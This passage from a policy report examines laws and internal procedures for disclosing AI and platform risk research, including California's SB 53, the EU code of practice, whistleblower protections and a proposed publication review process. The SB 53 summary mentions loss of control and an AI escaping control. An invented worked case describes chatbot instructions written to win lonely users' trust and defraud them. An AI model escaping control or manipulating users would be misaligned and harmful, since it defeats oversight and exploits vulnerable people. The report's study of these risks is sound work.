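The Commission has mostly had to enforce the easier part of the article, which covers access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access. Researchers could apply for non-public data only from October 29, 2025. By late 2026 they had had about a year to apply, pass the checks and analyse the data, which is a short time for studying harms that may take years to develop.

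Article 40 does not require a company to release a report it has already written. If Meta does not publish a study, a European academic can try to repeat it, but she has to think of the research question herself.

### What AI developers have to disclose

California was the first American state to pass a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

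The law is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sends different information to different readers:

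| Information | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | Public | Yearly review; major changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Summary of a model's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Public | By the model's release |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
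| Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

A company can meet the second duty with a system card. It may redact trade secrets, information protected by another law, and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check later whether the company had removed an unfavorable test result by calling it a trade secret.

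#### Which internal research the law covers

SB 53 covers internal risk research only if it is part of an assessment of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning would fall outside it, and so would Anthropic's study of users who regretted following Claude's advice. Both companies published this work voluntarily, and the law would not have stopped them from withholding it. It also does not affect the five projects that OpenAI's Chris Lehane is said to have dropped.

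Even for catastrophic risks, the public receives summaries rather than the research itself. If a company uses a model only internally, the public gets no report on it. An earlier draft of the bill, outlined in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), provided for publishing assessments of internal use. Under the final version, companies instead send summaries to the state, and these are exempt from public records requests. Another draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature dropped that requirement too.

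The law is stronger where a company has made a promise. A large developer must follow its own published framework, so it cannot skip a test it has committed to there just because it fears the result. This makes the framework a little like an entry in a trial register. A company can still promise less, because the law lets it decide what counts as a dangerous capability and how to test for it.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban could apply to extreme framing, but it would be hard to enforce against a cautious phrase that leaves out some uncertainty.

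Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law was written to address whether companies do what they promise in their frameworks, and the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers in OpenAI's system cards raises that kind of question. OpenAI says it complied. The state's first yearly summaries of incidents and employees' reports are due from January 1, 2027, with companies' names removed.

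#### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with redactions, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under that agreement, the law was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it could not affect what companies published in 2026.

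The EU relies more on regulators than on public reports, a contrast that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also draws. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each model, including evaluation results. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

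European officials can therefore see much more than the European public can. This helps if they have the time and expertise to question a company's tests, but it is less useful to an academic who might have spotted a flaw in those tests, or to a school deciding whether to let pupils use a chatbot. What officials see still depends on what the company has chosen to investigate, although the code asks companies to consider a broader range of possible risks than California's definition covers.

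### Protection for employees who report a danger

A company's employees may know about findings that do not appear in any register or published summary. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees released an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about advanced AI. An Assembly analysis of an earlier California bill quotes their complaint that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what the companies knew about risks.

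SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using a contract or policy to stop them from reporting it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

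These protections have several limits:

- **Who:** They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An economist who studies job losses would probably not qualify.
- **What:** The employee must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53.
- **To whom:** She can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, academics or outside evaluators.

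The last limit could matter in a case like Tomek Korbak's. He says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and talking to METR would not by itself count as a protected disclosure under these provisions.

Other California law protects all employees who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities, and EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act. But plenty of harm breaks no law. Suppose the manager in the chatbot example files away the researcher's report on teenagers' sleep. No single incident has injured 50 people, and keeping the report private may be legal, so these laws give the researcher little protection if she sends it to a newspaper. The evidence that Meta researchers gave Congress about children in virtual reality would not have fit SB 53's definition of catastrophe either.

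The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced on May 15 with sponsors from both parties, would close part of this gap by protecting people who report security weaknesses or "AI violations". These violations include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. A researcher could argue that widespread sleep loss among teenagers meets that test, though a company would dispute how substantial or specific the danger is.

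Senator Chuck Grassley, chief sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has pointed to the chilling effect of non-disclosure and severance agreements, and 22 groups have written in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

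Even a strong whistleblower law lets an employee report a finding only to certain people. An attorney general can investigate a report on a dangerous model, but California exempts such reports from its public records law. Protection after a dismissal also does not give a researcher permission to submit her paper to a journal.

### Which failures each tool can address

| Tool | Suppression | Delay | Framing | Non-pursuit |
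|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial register with results | Shows which results are missing | One-year deadline, rarely enforced | Shows changed outcomes | Can reveal a trial that stopped early, but not one that never began |
| Article 40 | Outsiders may find the same harm independently | Outsiders need not wait for the company's paper | Outsiders can do their own analysis | Outsiders can run a study the company avoided |
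| California's SB 53 | Requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Summaries due by a model's release | Bans materially misleading statements | Company must do the assessments its framework promises |
| Whistleblower protection | Some staff can report a hidden danger to authorities | They can report before the company publishes | They can report misleading claims about catastrophic risk | They can report a cancelled test if dropping it broke the law or left a serious danger |

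Registers have the best record against suppression because outsiders can use them without an insider's help. They are much weaker against non-pursuit, and a strict duty to publish could make it worse if companies respond by testing less. Article 40 avoids that problem by letting outsiders do the research, but they can only use data the platform has collected.

Regulators can also order a company to do a study. The FDA often approves a drug or device on condition that the maker investigates its safety or effectiveness afterwards. Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) found from the agency's records that many of these studies are behind schedule or overdue. A company can thus delay an unwelcome result for years while still selling the product.

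The record is better for studies that companies agreed to, or that the FDA required, when it approved a drug. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (RAPS, 2026) reports that companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined and had made most of the results public.

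## Safeguards for publishing safety research at AI companies

Laws that require AI companies to disclose catastrophic risks usually don't cover a finding that a chatbot harms some of its users. Whether the public sees such a finding depends on how the company reviews its own research. Better rules could make these findings harder to suppress, but they would have to allow some secrecy because a few results are dangerous to publish. Virologists, OpenAI and security researchers have all had to decide what to withhold and for how long.

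### When withholding is justified

#### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Both teams had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Health officials needed to know that H5N1 could change in this way, but the papers also described how to make the altered virus.

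The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, about two H5N1 studies. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out details that would let someone repeat the experiments (NIH, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). Board members called this a first (CIDRAP, *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*). The board had no legal power over the journals (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). The journals agreed anyway, though *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

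That plan never worked. According to board member Ken Berns, quoted in *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and "no agency was willing to take it on". In March 2012 the board looked at revised manuscripts and new evidence, then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

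According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board supports publishing research unless someone could directly misuse it to create a significant, near-term danger, or the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. Most members thought the mutations in the revised papers did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The six dissenters thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the work. Eighteen experts applied the same rule to the same manuscript and disagreed, so even a carefully worded rule leaves a lot to judgement.

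#### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company said it was unsure about the decision and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

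OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime, it let four research organisations study the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes the stages as allowing time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. One partner, Cornell University, found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. Another, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

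It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. Within six months OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so a determined propagandist might not have had to wait for OpenAI to release it. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

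GPT-2 also differs from most cases in this field because OpenAI withheld a product and published the research, whereas a company that withholds a study of its chatbot's harms does the reverse. But OpenAI set a date for reconsidering the decision and let outsiders examine what it had withheld.

#### Software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish the details after a deadline, which gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly.

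Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, has given makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team now considers this too slow because AI helps attackers find the same flaws independently, and because attackers can work out an attack from a published fix almost immediately. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

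Google Project Zero will now publicly disclose a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Anthropic is cutting its own period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (Anthropic, 2026, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*). The change takes effect in 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

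Project Zero also tells the public that a flaw exists before it publishes the details, and Willis (2025) announced a trial in which it does so within about a week of contacting the maker. One entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists Apple's macOS Frameworks, the date of the report (October 30, 2026) and the deadline (January 28, 2027). Apple's customers can see from the entry that there is a problem and when they can read about it, and the entry gives attackers very little information.

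### A test for withholding

These cases suggest four conditions for withholding part of a risk finding. This report combines them into a new test, which none of the organisations above has adopted in this form.

1. The company names the specific harm that publication would cause, including who could cause it and how.
2. It withholds only the detail that makes the harm possible.
3. It sets an end date.
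4. It tells someone outside the company who can act on the finding.

None of the three cases clearly meets all four:

| Condition | H5N1 papers | GPT-2 | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific harm | Someone could recreate an airborne virus | Broad list of misuses | Attackers could exploit the flaw before a fix |
| Only the harmful detail | Methods; conclusions would still appear | Full model, data and code; paper appeared | Technical details; Project Zero names the product within about a week |
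| End date | None in the recommendation | Public discussion after six months | 90 days at Project Zero, falling to 30 |
| Someone outside | No agency would distribute the details | Four research organisations | The software's maker, but not necessarily anyone independent of it |

The effect of the end date should depend on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw, after which the details are much less useful to attackers. A recipe for a biological virus has no such fix, so publishing it automatically after 90 days would be reckless. In such cases, the company's permission to withhold the research should expire on the end date unless an outside authority renews it. The company would then have to keep justifying the delay and could not make it permanent by doing nothing.

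The test would rule out many of the reasons companies have reportedly given for keeping research private. Publishing Project Mercury would not have helped anyone hurt Facebook's users, even if Meta was right that the method was flawed. A fall in sales or a lawsuit may harm the company, but neither counts as harm under the first condition.

### A procedure for deciding

Someone at the company has to apply the test, and employees need a way to object if they think it was applied badly. The procedure below is also a synthesis of existing proposals. It draws mainly on *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and universities. That paper deals mostly with the misuse of published research, so it needs additions to address companies that hide unfavorable findings.

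#### A register that opens before results

Staff would enter each study of possible harm in an internal register before seeing any results. Each entry would state the research question, main outcome, planned number of participants and expected end date. An outside organisation would hold a time-stamped copy, and the public would see at least the subject and start date. The register would make suppression easier to notice and leave a record when a manager stops a study early.

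Clinical trial registers and Project Zero's list are the obvious precedents. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go further and suggest governments could require companies to release internal research after a set time. Failing that, they suggest companies disclose which experiments they are running, even without the results.

A company could evade the register by looking at the data first and registering only the studies with convenient answers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn of this in studies that a journal has agreed in advance to publish. Plans also change after registration. One paper from the 2020 election collaboration disclosed about three dozen deviations from its plan. An outside auditor could compare the register with logs of who opened which data and when. But without a rule for casual queries, analysts would spend too much time filling in forms. The company could require registration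 as soon as anyone shares a result about harm with people outside the immediate team, and mark such entries as late.

#### A deadline and a closed list of grounds

The company would have 30 days to decide on a finished draft. If it missed the deadline, the researchers could publish. This would keep delays from blocking publication, including unintended ones where a paper sits in a lawyer's inbox until the researchers give up. Project Zero's fixed disclosure deadlines are the precedent. The company could try to extend the review by repeatedly asking questions, so reviewers should get one round of questions and no more than ten extra days.

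Reviewers could ask for a cut or a delay only on these grounds:

- the text identifies a person who has not agreed to it
- a specific misuse meets the four-part test
- a trade secret appears that readers don't need in order to understand or check the finding
- a law or an existing contract with a third party forbids publication.

Reviewers could also point out errors, which the authors would have to correct or answer in writing. The list of permitted objections would not include a product launch, a lawsuit, bad publicity or the lack of a solution. A closed list prevents the company from suppressing or reframing research for reasons nobody has to defend. Meta accepted a similar limit in the 2020 election study, when it gave up the right to block papers over their findings.

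The company could evade the list by stretching "misuse" or "trade secret" to cover whatever it disliked. Partnership on AI acknowledges that outsiders struggle to tell real safety concerns from efforts to protect valuable technology. Figures from biology give a rough idea of how rare real danger is. Holtcamp describes two reviews of research documents from the US National Institutes of Health. One flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress summaries as possibly open to misuse. The other initially flagged 1.6% of 734 documents as a serious concern, but a closer look found none with results that could readily be used to harm the public. AI research may be riskier, but a company that cited misuse in a third of its studies of lonely users would need to explain why its rate was so high.

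#### Written reasons

Anyone requesting a change would have to do so in writing, giving their name, the passage and the reason. The register would keep the original draft and each request. Researchers at Google and Meta have described softened wording that readers could not have detected from the final text. Written requests would let an auditor see this kind of framing.

Partnership on AI suggests that papers should report any corporate edits, but it leaves open how to enforce this. One way would be to publish the list of requested edits with the paper, with hazardous details removed. Managers could evade this rule by asking for changes informally before the author submits anything, so the company would have to treat any unrecorded request as a breach of the procedure, and the author would need to feel safe reporting it.

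#### An independent decision-maker and an appeal

One named person with no responsibility for products, publicity or defending lawsuits would decide whether research is published. Lawyers could still advise on what the law requires. The main aim is to keep people whose budgets or cases depend on a finding from making that decision. The 2013 American rules for funding certain H5N1 experiments are a partial precedent. Epstein explains that they moved the review above the agency paying for the research, to reduce conflicts of interest.

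The decision-maker would also need advisers who understand security. Holtcamp describes a paper on a mousepox virus that killed mice normally resistant to it. Someone might have applied the same technique to smallpox, but neither the authors nor the editors had access to the classified information they needed to judge that risk.

A company could weaken the review office by appointing a decision-maker who hopes to return to the product team next year, or by giving the office one assistant to handle 200 papers. A fixed term, a published budget and a rule that only the board can dismiss the decision-maker would make this harder.

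Either the authors or the reviewer who raised an objection could appeal to a panel of three, two of them from outside the company, which would have 14 days to decide. Appeals can correct mistakes as well as bad faith. The NSABB, for example, changed its position after the H5N1 researchers clarified their results. The panel should publish its vote and any dissent, as the NSABB did. Otherwise the company could fill the panel with friendly academics and nobody would notice how they voted.

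#### A full version for an authority

Whenever the public version leaves something out, an outside authority would receive the complete one within a week, so that redaction could not remove the evidence altogether. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for outside audits, with a summary or redacted report for the public and the full report for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Giving a risk finding only to the board is not enough, because its members have a duty to the company.

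The H5N1 case shows why the company should choose the authority before it needs one. California's confidential channel covers catastrophic risks, so for a study of emotional dependence the company might approach a state attorney general or a public AI safety institute. The company could evade this safeguard by choosing an office with no technical staff, or by hiding one important file among 500 trivial ones. The authority should be able to ask questions and publish its own warning.

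#### Yearly counts

Each year the company would publish how many studies of possible harm it had begun, released, delayed, withheld and stopped early, broken down by subject. For example, it might report that it had begun 60 studies, released 38 in full and five with cuts, withheld three, stopped six early and was still running eight. Readers of the 43 published papers would then know that 17 other studies existed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect registration to reveal the proportion of industry research that goes unpublished.

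The counts would be easy to manipulate. A company could split one harmless study into five or relabel an awkward one as product analytics. An auditor should check a random sample of projects, including some that the company says don't belong on the register.

#### Protection for authors

A company would promise not to punish anyone for submitting a paper, appealing or contacting the authority. Current whistleblower laws protect only some of these people. The company would also let authors say publicly that it had withheld a finding, and on what ground, without revealing the withheld detail. These promises address self-censorship by employees who avoid writing a paper because it might hurt their careers. Partnership on AI asks research leaders to commend staff who identify harmful consequences, which is easy to do but difficult to verify.

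Few managers who punish a researcher for publishing would record that as the reason. They might instead give her a mediocre review or reject her next request for data. The auditor could compare the promotions and departures of researchers who wrote unwelcome papers with those of their colleagues over the two years after each paper. With only a handful of such researchers, the comparison would be weak evidence, but the company would know that someone was checking.

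### A worked case

Suppose a company's chatbot can start conversations by itself, and researchers want to know whether this feature makes people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They recruit 8,000 adults, switch the feature off for a random half, and give everyone a questionnaire after 12 weeks. The statistics in this invented case are realistic.

Among all participants, 5.6% of those with the feature score as dependent, compared with 5.0% of those without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the researchers also planned to look separately at the 800 participants who were loneliest at the start. In that group the figures are 20% and 12%, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

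The researchers also test whether a criminal could exploit the effect. They write instructions that make the chatbot win a lonely person's trust and then ask for money, and try them on simulated users. The instructions work, and the researchers print them in full in an appendix.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 11 | The team registers the main outcome, the separate analysis of lonely users and the possible misuse |
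| February 1 to April 26 | The experiment runs |
| May 17 | The authors submit a 41-page draft, so the company must decide by June 16 |
| June 9 | The decision-maker rules on the draft |
| June 11 | The authors appeal against one cut |
| June 14 | The chosen authority receives the complete paper |
| June 23 | The appeal panel decides |
| June 30 | The company publishes the paper without the instructions |
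| September 7 | The permission to withhold the instructions runs out unless the authority renews it |

By June 9 the decision-maker has received five requests. The product manager wants to wait for a relaunch in September. A lawyer wants to delete the sentence saying that the feature worsened dependence among lonely users. The decision-maker rejects both of these requests because neither a relaunch nor a possible lawsuit is a permitted reason.

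The communications team asks for the abstract to report only the overall result. That is not a permitted ground either, but the request is partly reasonable because the authors registered the overall result as their main outcome. The authors report both results in the same sentence and move neither to an appendix.

A security specialist objects to the instructions. This case meets the four-part test. Criminals could copy the instructions to defraud lonely people, and removing three pages would prevent that. The decision-maker sets an end date 90 days away and sends the complete paper to the authority and the instructions to other chatbot developers. Readers of the public version still learn that such instructions exist and how often they worked.

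Finally, the product team calls the number of people using the feature a trade secret. The decision-maker agrees to remove it, but the authors appeal, arguing that readers need it to judge the size of the problem. If 10 million people use the feature and a tenth of them are as lonely as the 800 participants, the feature could make about 80,000 more people dependent. The panel lets the company round the number but not remove it.

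On September 7 the company's own chatbot no longer follows the instructions, but a competitor's still does. The authority renews the permission once, until October 22. The competitor fixes its model in early October, and the company publishes the three pages on the new end date.

The procedure works here because the study was on the register. If a manager had said in December that research on loneliness should wait until next year, there would have been no draft, no deadline and nothing to appeal.

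### Objections

#### Companies would start fewer studies

Economic models predict that a duty to publish discourages testing, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues also worry about this. They think disclosing only which experiments a company runs would still help, and they see it as a red flag if a company refuses to do research unless it stays private. The yearly counts would make such a refusal easier to see. If a company had begun nine studies of dependence in 2027 and none in 2028, journalists could ask why.

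That would not bring back the nine studies, though, and no review procedure could. Someone outside the company would need the power to require the missing study or carry it out. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI among the risks that outside auditors should examine, so an auditor could at least ask what a company had done to investigate it.

#### Lawsuits would become easier to win

A register and a file of written reasons would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, who might read a company's own study of lonely users to a jury. But courts already order companies to hand over drafts and messages, as they have with Meta, and a company without a register may have to explain why its lawyers asked for changes that nobody recorded. A complete record can also help the defence. In the worked case, it would show that the company looked for a harm, published what it found and fixed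 its chatbot.

The record will help or hurt the company depending on what it does after the finding. If it publishes the paper but leaves the feature unchanged for lonely users, it has supplied evidence against itself. The law could reduce the risk for companies that behave well. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that protect good-faith safety research and auditing while still allowing victims to sue. Lawmakers could extend the idea by preventing plaintiffs from using the mere decision to study a risk as evidence of negligence, but they should not protect a company that found a danger and ignored it.

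#### Rivals would gain

If only one company publishes a finding about dependence, its competitors can advertise their chatbots as safer without having tested them. They might also learn something from the paper about how the product works, but this is a smaller problem because the list of grounds protects trade secrets that readers don't need. Secrecy may also not last as long as companies expect. Several groups replicated GPT-2 within months, and Project Zero now assumes that other people will soon find the same flaws it does.

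Any company that adopts the procedure alone would face the advertising problem, which is a good reason to apply the rules to all large developers at once, by law or through a shared commitment. Epstein notes that the 2024 version of American policy on dangerous pathogens still covers only government-funded research, and that extending it to private research would take new regulations or a new law. Most AI research at large companies is privately funded, so rules attached to public grants would miss nearly all of it.

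#### Review boards would be captured

Outside panel members may want consulting work, access to data or a job at the company, and because the field is small, some will have worked there already. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose financial ties and that people moving between a company and the body that checks it observe a waiting period, and both safeguards would suit an appeal panel too. They also want a separate organisation to hold the auditors accountable.

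Partnership on AI warns of the subtler problem that a company could draw attention to less troublesome risks and away from those tied to its main business. In the worked case, the panel might spend weeks on the criminal's instructions, which everyone agrees are bad, and approve a weak account of how the feature affects lonely customers.

Published votes would help outsiders notice a panel that always agrees with the company. If a panel has sided with the company in all 40 appeals, the company's decisions may all have been good, or the panel may have stopped doing its job. The authority holds the complete papers and can read a few to find out which.
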